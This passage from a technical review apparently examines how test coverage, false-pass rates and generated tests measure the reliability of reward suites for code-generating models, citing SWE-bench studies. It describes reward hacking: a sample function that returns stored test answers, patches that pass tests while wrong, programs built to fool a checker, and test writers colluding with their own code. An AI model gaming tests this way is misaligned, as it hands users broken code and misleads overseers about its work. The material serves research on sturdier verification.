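Any test then gives 100% statement coverage of the reference solution, and the missing test goes unnoticed. Some requirements have no code of their own in any reasonable solution. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted list without changing the original list. A test that checks only the order of the result can run every line without checking that the original list is unchanged.

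**An extra branch.** Now suppose the suite has all three tests, which cover 100% of the reference. The policy includes the rule for −1 but adds a shortcut after it, to avoid looping over long ranges:

```python
    if m - n > 1000:
        return bin((n + m) // 2)
```

The operator `//` drops the fraction instead of rounding. For inputs 1 and 2002, the average is 1001.5 and the answer should be 1002, but the shortcut gives 1001. All three tests use short ranges, so the program passes. The tests run seven of its eight statements, or 88%, and a coverage tool would mark the shortcut as uncovered.

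This alarm doesn't prove that the program is wrong, since a shortcut that rounded correctly would have the same coverage. The alarm would also disappear if the policy used the faulty formula for every range. All three tests have inputs with an even sum, so there is no fraction to drop. The program would still pass, and the tests would run every statement in it.

**Stored answers.** A third program contains only the answers to the tests:

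```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    answers = {(1, 5): '0b11', (7, 13): '0b1010', (7, 5): -1}
    return answers.get((n, m))
```

It returns nothing useful for any other input. Each test runs both statements, so coverage is 100% on the submission as well as the reference.

| Submission | Tests in the suite | Statement coverage of the reference | Statement coverage of the submission | Figure that raises an alarm |
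|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | first two | 83% | 100% | reference |
| Extra branch | all three | 100% | 88% | submission |
| Stored answers | all three | 100% | 100% | neither |

Measuring coverage on the submissions therefore reveals only the extra branch. Coverage of the reference is still needed, because no other figure revealed the missing rule.

### Measuring the submissions

Measuring the coverage of the policy's programs is straightforward once they are written. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) did this for programs that four models wrote for LiveCodeBench tasks, using up to ten inputs per task. The inputs ran 92% to 94% of the programs' lines and 87% to 89% of their branches. More than a tenth of the branches never ran, so the code in them could not have affected the results on those inputs.

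*CVeDRL* (2026) describes the consequence with a simple probability model. Let *p* be the probability that a test's assertion is valid, and let *r* be the probability that the test runs a faulty branch of the submission. A correct program passes with probability *p*. A wrong one passes with probability

1 − *p* · *r*.

If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, a correct program has a 90% chance of passing and a wrong one has a 28% chance. If the faulty branch is hard to reach and *r* is only 0.1, the wrong program's chance rises to 91%, and passing is no longer evidence of correctness. In general, passing is evidence of correctness only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*).

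The value of *r* depends on the submission's own branches, so coverage of the reference does not determine it. The model is also optimistic because it assumes that any valid test that runs a faulty branch exposes the fault. All the tests with *n* below *m* would run the formula that drops fractions, but none would expose the fault.

### Change coverage

For tasks in an existing codebase, the reference solution is usually a *patch*, a set of changes to a few files. Coverage of the whole codebase would be a poor measure of how well tests exercise such a small change. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced *change coverage* in *SWT-Bench*. It is the share of executable lines changed by the reference patch that are run by the new tests. In their benchmark, a model receives a bug report and has to write tests that fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward.

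The formula is

change coverage = (*R* + *A*) / (*R*\* + *A*\*).

*R* is the number of removed or rewritten lines that the new tests run in the old version of the code. *A* is the number of added or rewritten lines that they run in the repaired version. *R*\* and *A*\* are the numbers of such lines that count as executable, meaning that the project's older tests or the developers' tests for the repair run them.

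Suppose a patch removes two lines and adds ten, and the existing and developer-written tests run both removed lines and eight of the added ones. If a model's tests run one of those removed lines and six of those added ones, change coverage is 70% (7 of 10). The two added lines that none of the existing or developer-written tests run are excluded, so the score can reach 100% without them, and running them does not raise it.

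The developers' tests for each repair covered an average of only 72.0% of the changed lines. Only the projects' older tests ran the rest. A score below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean that new tests are worse than the developers'.

Two later papers use the same measure. *Echo* (2026) reports results on a checked subset of the benchmark, and *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to eight programming languages. In the table, a suite succeeds if none of its tests fails after the repair and at least one goes from failing to passing.

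| Test writer | Change coverage, all suites | Successful suites | Other suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent+ with GPT-4 (Mündler and colleagues) | 27.6% | 69.4% | 18.0% |
| Echo | 58.5% | 76.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 (Kusama and colleagues) | 50.9% | 58.9% | 37.4% |

Successful suites have much higher change coverage, but part of this gap is inevitable, because a test can hardly fail before a repair and pass after it without running something the repair changed. Even the successful suites written with Claude Opus 5 missed about 41% of the changed lines on average, so a suite can reproduce a bug without running the whole repair.

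Change coverage can reveal tests that would let an incomplete repair pass. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects for which models write patches. The developers changed how a function in the web framework Django formats text, and updated a second function that reads this text when it processes web addresses. An agent changed only the first function, and its patch passed because the tests checked only that function. Measuring change coverage on the developers' patch would have shown that the tests never ran the second edit. Measuring it on the agent's patch would not have shown this, because that patch didn't contain the edit.

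Most of the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found would be harder to see this way. They made altered versions of the reference patches and kept those that still passed all the tests. At least one version survived for 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. They then examined 77 of these tasks by hand:

| Main weakness in the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 |
| Part of the patch not run | 15 |
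| Weak assertions | 13 |
| Missing conditions in the environment | 6 |

Only 15 of the 77 were mainly coverage gaps. In one task, the repair had to pass several security settings to another program, but the test tried only one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) similarly distinguishes coverage gaps from "semantic blind spots". A language model had screened out altered versions that seemed equivalent to the reference, but it may have missed some equivalent ones, so 77% is probably somewhat too high.

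Li and colleagues then generated 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. Line coverage of the code around the patches rose by 10.8 percentage points and branch coverage by 9.5. The success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop came from running more code, because the new tests also used new inputs and checked more results.

Change coverage also doesn't measure code that only the submission changes. Suppose the reference patch adds the rule for −1 to a version of `rounded_avg` that lacked it. The test with 7 and 5 would give 100% change coverage, even if a submission added the faulty shortcut along with the rule.

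### Patches that pass but behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked for such differences in 877 patches that three tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified. All had passed the benchmark's tests, which come only from the test files that developers edited when fixing the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed. One patch, for example, encoded session data in a way that the project's decoding function could not read.

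To find differences that the developers' tests missed, a language model compared each patch with the reference and tried to write a test that passed on one and failed on the other. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these and classified the cause of each difference:

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behavior in different ways | 36 |
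| The tool's patch makes an extra change | 21 |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 |
| The tool's patch omits a change | 4 |

A different result is not always wrong. The researchers judged 22 of the 77 patches certainly incorrect and four certainly correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the behavior in question. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which may be too low because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong.

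Faulty extra changes caused eight of the 22 certain errors, or 36.4%. Extra changes were also about five times as common as omissions among the 77 patches. The sample contains only patches that passed the tests, so this doesn't show that the tools rarely omit anything. The developers wrote the tests for their own repair, so a patch that omits part of that repair is more likely to fail, but the tests may never exercise a change that the developers didn't make.

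Wang and colleagues did not measure coverage of the submitted patches, so it is unclear how many errors coverage would have revealed. Their examples suggest that it would have revealed some and missed others. One patch tried to catch an exception type that the program had not defined, in a branch that no test entered. Coverage of the submission would have shown that the branch was not run. Another patch repeated a line that adds an item to a list, which created duplicates. A test that ran the first copy would probably have run the second too.

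A third patch was meant to fix a mathematics library that wrongly rejected valid coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off, which also let invalid coordinates through. An ordinary test with the setting on and the issue's test with it off would together cover both outcomes of the new condition, but only a test with an invalid coordinate and the setting off would reveal the fault.

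The researchers also tried two general coverage-driven test generators, CoverUp and Pynguin, on 133 of the patches. Both tools wrote tests for the reference version. None of these tests distinguished a submission from the reference, whereas the method that compared the patches directly did so for 56. Much of this gap came from technical failures, since CoverUp produced tests for only 40 patches and Pynguin for three. But CoverUp's tests found no difference in those 40 either.

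False passes may be less common when submissions stay close to the reference. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives models a nearly correct program to repair. Of 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference, four (1.85%) were wrong. The paper cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 from LiveCodeBench, and suggests that the rate is lower for repairs because they usually change little. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the comparison only weakly supports this explanation.

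### Correct programs that the tests reject

A suite checked on only one solution can also fail correct programs. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran suites written by coding agents on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, using the official tests to decide which patches were correct. The agent with the best overall score, which used GPT-5.6-sol, wrote suites that failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch for 59% of the tasks. Its suites also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of the tasks.

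On average, this agent's suites rejected 89% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. One suite required an error when a server setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests required one. The reference solution happened to raise this error, so running the suite on it could not reveal the problem.

Tests of security features have a similar problem if they check where a solution puts its protection. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) instead generated tests that attempt an attack and check whether it succeeds. A program can then pass whether it blocks an unauthorized visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting it. These tests rejected secure programs at a rate 83% lower than human-written tests for the same tasks.

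The reference solution may also be wrong. *CodeAssay* (2026) cites an audit that found defects in the reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval's problems. A suite that takes its expected outputs from a faulty reference can have full coverage and still penalize a policy for a correct program.

### How training increases false passes

A programmer's mistakes normally get past the tests by accident, but training makes programs more likely because they pass, even if they are wrong. Suppose that 4% of a policy's first programs for a task are correct, 1% are false passes (incorrect programs that pass the tests) and 95% fail. If training raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor until almost all programs pass, the ratio of correct programs to false passes stays at four to one. False passes then make up about 20% of the policy's programs instead of 1%, although the test suite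 has not changed. If the policy could produce no correct programs but some false passes, nearly all its programs would end up as false passes.

The ratio can also change. A trick that works on many tasks, such as hardcoding the example answers from the task description, earns rewards on all of them, so it may become common faster than a correct algorithm that solves only one kind of task. By contrast, an extra branch that no test enters has no effect on the reward, so training neither favors nor corrects a fault there.

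The experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much easier it is to get faulty code past tests on purpose than by chance. When they made small random edits to the reference patches, at least one edit passed the tests in 50 of the 500 tasks. When they showed a language model the tests and asked for plausible errors likely to pass them, the number of tasks rose to 380. The model could also make larger changes, so knowledge of the tests does not explain the whole difference. A policy usually can't read the tests, but rewards give it some of the same information over many attempts.

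Older program repair tools are a precedent because they searched for patches that passed a given set of tests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which only 11 of 84 passing patches for Defects4J bugs were correct. Another study from that year found that most such patches were equivalent to deleting functionality. The tools on SWE-bench Verified could not see the tests they had to pass, and an estimated 11% of their passing patches were wrong. The tools and projects differ too much for a direct comparison, but the older tools' much higher error rate is consistent with their having searched for any patch that passed the tests.

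*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a deliberately flawed code checker on 100 incorrect programs. The checker accepted 55.7% of them on average, including some that fitted only the visible tests and some that printed output to fool the checker. A stricter checker accepted none. The researchers constructed these programs as attacks, so the figure shows that a policy could exploit the flawed checker but doesn't measure how often it would. In the short training run described earlier, Zhang found that weak tests made little difference to a small model's performance on other problems.

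Adding the submission's coverage to the reward would not remove the incentive to cheat. A policy could raise that coverage by deleting code for unusual inputs, as in the version of `rounded_avg` without the rule for −1, or by replacing the whole calculation with stored answers.

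## Using coverage to accept or reject a reward suite

A developer can measure a reward suite's coverage on the reference solution before training starts, and low coverage is a good reason to reject or repair the suite. If no test runs a particular line of the reference, the developer can change what that line does and every test will still pass, as with the rule for −1 in `rounded_avg` when only the first two tests are used. Each uncovered line that the task needs therefore lets the developer construct a false pass.

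A coverage percentage doesn't show which lines the tests miss. One uncovered line in a hundred may contain the task's central rule, while ten others may only write debugging messages. The builder has to read each uncovered line and either add a test for it or decide that it doesn't need one.

High coverage is not enough reason to accept a suite. The policy's programs contain code that the reference lacks, and a test can run a line with an input that doesn't expose a bug, or check too little of the result. Coverage also can't show whether the suite accepts correct programs. For example, a test that requires the reference's exact error message covers the same lines as one that accepts any clear message.

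The best argument for relying on high coverage is that it correlated with better fault detection in comparisons between projects and between language models. A builder who knows nothing else about two suites should therefore prefer one with 95% coverage to one with 40%. But the correlation across projects was much weaker above 80% coverage, and a builder who generates tests until few lines remain uncovered will mostly be choosing between suites in that range.

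### Adding tests for uncovered lines and for wrong patches

In March 2026, *SWE-ABS* described a way to strengthen existing suites that uses coverage first and wrong programs second. For each task, it follows these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests.
2. It looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message, and loosens them.
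3. A slicing tool finds the code related to the patch. It follows values from the changed lines to the lines that use them, and back to the lines that supply them, within the same function or class.
4. A coverage tool lists the related lines that no test runs, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.
5. GPT-5 writes plausible wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference.
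6. GPT-5 writes a test to reject each wrong patch that still passes. If a patch that behaves like the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One task shows why the last two steps can find weaknesses that coverage misses. The task was to make the astronomy library Astropy recognize the marker "NO" in a data file regardless of case. The reference patch converts the text to capitals before comparing it. A wrong patch that recognized only "NO" and "no" passed the existing tests, which used just those two spellings. Looking for uncovered lines would not have revealed that the tests also needed "No".

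The researchers applied the method to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), including at least one on 251 tasks (50.2%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The method cost about $2.50 per task.

The table shows the results as the researchers added each stage.

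| Tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

The initial tests account for 76% of the 251 tasks, the coverage stage for 3% and the wrong patches for 21%. (The paper's text gives 44 extra tasks for the wrong patches, but its table gives 53.) The order of the stages puts coverage at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 could see the reference patch when it wrote the initial tests, which probably ran much of the related code already. Coverage might have helped more if the researchers had started with only the developers' tests. But the tests against wrong patches came last, when they could add only what the earlier stages had missed, and they still added far more than the coverage stage did.

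A new test may be too strict and reject a correct patch. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks (10.6%) with tests that enforced details of the reference patch. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest that occurred when it displayed certain values. The reference patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required this limit although the issue did not mention it.

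The researchers corrected these tests before reporting their main results. Without the 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, so about 23% of the rejections came from tasks whose tests had needed correction. The 10.6% that *SWE-ABS* calls its false-negative rate is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Leaving out the human check would still be risky, because even after GPT-5 had tried to loosen overly strict tests, about a tenth of the tasks had tests that would have penalized a policy for solving the problem differently.

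### Running the suite on known programs

A builder can also measure a suite directly, by collecting correct and incorrect programs for the task and counting how many of each the suite accepts. Lu and colleagues did this in SWEPatchTest, their benchmark of suites written by coding agents. They started with 1,144 tasks and removed those that were too easy or whose official tests seemed weak or too closely tied to the reference. For the remaining 619, they collected patches from many agents, used the official tests to sort them into correct and incorrect groups, and removed near-duplicates from each group. Each task has an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches.

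They score a suite in four ways. *Reference recognition* requires the suite to fail on the original code and pass on the reference patch. They also measure the share of incorrect patches the suite rejects and the share of correct patches it accepts. *Joint validation* requires the suite to recognize the reference, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one. The table shows the averages for four agents.

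| Agent's model | Reference recognition | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |

Joint validation is a strict standard. A suite with an independent 99% chance of rejecting each incorrect patch would reject all 89 only 41% of the time, so the low scores partly reflect the size of the pools. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant. The two middle columns are easier to interpret.

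A builder who tests a suite only on incorrect programs would not notice how many correct ones it rejects. On tasks from DeepSWE, one of the three source benchmarks, the suites from GPT-5.6-sol rejected 97% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones.

The results also depend on the official tests that supplied the labels. If those tests accept a wrong patch, a better suite is marked wrong for rejecting it. In one task, the official tests checked the order of a list of network addresses, while the generated test did not. The issue did not specify an order, so the disagreement does not show which test was right.

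Zhang used a check that needed fewer resources on short problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed a much larger generated suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share among programs rewarded during training. On the 77 training tasks where Zhang had found a problem this way, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other 173. The larger suite also rejected some acceptable programs, so not all of these failures were false passes.

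A sample this small can easily miss a problem. On one task, with a second model, all four programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger suite, but during training more than half of the rewarded programs for that task failed the larger suite. Zhang calculates that four samples without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60%.

### From the false-pass rate to wrong rewards

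The *false-pass rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong programs that pass the suite. To find how many rewarded programs are wrong, the builder also needs the share *q* of the policy's programs that are correct and the share *a* of correct programs that pass. The wrong share of rewarded programs is

(1 − *q*) · *f* / (*q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *f*).

Suppose 5% of a policy's programs are correct and always pass, and 1% of the wrong ones pass. Out of 10,000 programs, 500 correct ones and 95 wrong ones pass. About 16% of the rewarded programs are then wrong, although the suite rejects 99% of wrong programs. The result depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds:

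| Correct programs | Wrong share of rewarded programs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |

The same suite is therefore least trustworthy on the tasks the policy finds hardest. If 5% of programs were correct, the average rates for GPT-5.6-sol's suites imply that about 81% of the rewarded patches would be wrong. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts incorrect patches as passing when their runs gave no clear result.

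A test suite's errors depend on the particular program and recur every time, unlike the random flips of test results that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied. The first example can look harmless if this difference is ignored. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if errors depend only on whether a program is correct, they multiply the average training signal by *a* − *f*. That is 0.99 in the first example, so the signal would shrink by only 1%.

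To estimate *f*, the builder can run the suite on a random sample of the policy's wrong programs. Suppose all 300 programs in the sample fail. If *f* were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on *f* is about 1%. When every program in the sample fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of programs.

Even this result could allow many wrong rewards. If 5% of the policy's programs are correct and the false-pass rate is at the bound, 16% of the rewarded programs would be wrong. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rewarded programs are wrong, the builder would need to run the suite on about 5,600 wrong programs without a false pass.

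The bound applies only to the distribution the builder sampled. A faulty program that makes up 0.1% of the policy's wrong programs has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 300. If it passes the suite, training can make it common. This shift did not appear in Zhang's training run, which was short and used small models. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late.

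Filtered or constructed pools don't support such a bound even before training. Lu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, so their rates describe the variety of patches, not how often a policy would write each one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports that the stricter checker accepted none of its wrong programs, but similarly warns that this result is limited to the generated cases.

The builder therefore has to repeat the check during training. Only the programs that earned the reward need checking, since a program that failed can't be a false pass. If 16% of the rewarded programs are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong program, though a person or a stronger suite still has to recognize it.

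### Rewards for models that write tests

Some researchers now train models to write tests and must choose what to reward. Liang and colleagues point out that rewarding one property, such as coverage, does not directly establish that another has improved.

*CVeDRL* rewards coverage. A generated test that passes on a correct program earns its branch coverage *c*, from 0 to 1. A test with a wrong expected output loses 1.5, and one that crashes loses 2. Trained this way, the model favored ordinary inputs and overlooked many boundary conditions. The researchers then replaced *c* with

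(e^(α*c*) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

which makes the last branches worth more. With α = 3, for example, raising coverage from 50% to 60% adds 0.08 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.27. Either version can give full credit for coverage to a test that runs every branch and checks only that the result is not null.

For this reason, *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives coverage no weight. In its basic reward, the mutation score counts for 80% and the share of tests that pass on the reference counts for 20%. A suite also earns a bonus if no other suite in its group beats it on quality or size without being worse on the other. Each test in a suite gets credit for the mutants it was the first to detect.

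The experiments used programming contest problems and incorrect programs that people had submitted. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model wrote tests that rejected 11.6% of these programs. After training, its tests rejected 44.6%. Branch coverage also rose from 23% to 65%, although the model received no reward for it. With the method of *MIST-RL* (2026), which rewards each new test for detecting mutants that earlier tests missed, the figure was 32.4%.

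Using mutants instead of coverage does not explain this improvement by itself. A model trained on the basic reward alone rejected only 10.0% of the incorrect programs, so the bonus and the credit for individual tests seem to have been essential. Huang and colleagues also did not train a model on coverage for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a model would have exploited the reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using execution results as the main reward and adding coverage when exploration matters, especially in fuzzing.

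Other methods reward tests for rejecting wrong programs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* starts by rewarding any new test whose expected output matches the reference solution's. This teaches the model to write valid tests, but many can be trivial. Once about 75% of the model's tests are valid, a test earns a reward only if it also makes a wrong program fail. When a small model was trained with the second reward from the start, it rarely wrote a test that met both conditions, so it had almost nothing to learn from for long periods.

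*ATGen* (2025) rewards tests for having correct expected outputs and for exposing faulty code. It keeps searching for programs that pass the generated tests but fail a trusted suite, and uses them as harder targets.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests. Half of the test model's reward is for valid tests and half is for tests that the code model's current programs fail. Using separate models avoids a form of collusion in which a single model that sees its own code can write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them.

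These methods differ in whether they can reward a test for catching a wrong program that passes the existing tests. The two-stage method can't, because it counts a program as wrong only if it fails an existing test. Code-A1 takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, so it can reward such a test. But if a task allows several correct answers, Code-A1 can also reward a test for rejecting a correct program whose answer differs from the reference's.

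Lu and colleagues used their pools of patches to choose examples for training a test writer. Training on examples chosen for how well they separated correct from incorrect patches led to suites that rejected 64% of incorrect patches and accepted 50% of correct ones. Training on the same amount of data chosen by reference recognition led to suites that rejected 59% of incorrect patches and accepted 44% of correct ones.

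Some evidence also suggests that building a reward suite around wrong programs helps the policy. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, had a model write faulty programs that passed some but not all of the existing tests. They then generated new tests and selected a varied set from those that rejected at least one of the programs. A 32-billion-parameter policy trained with these suites solved 67.8% of problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% when trained with the original suites. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, it solved 38.5% with the new suites and 35.6% with the originals.
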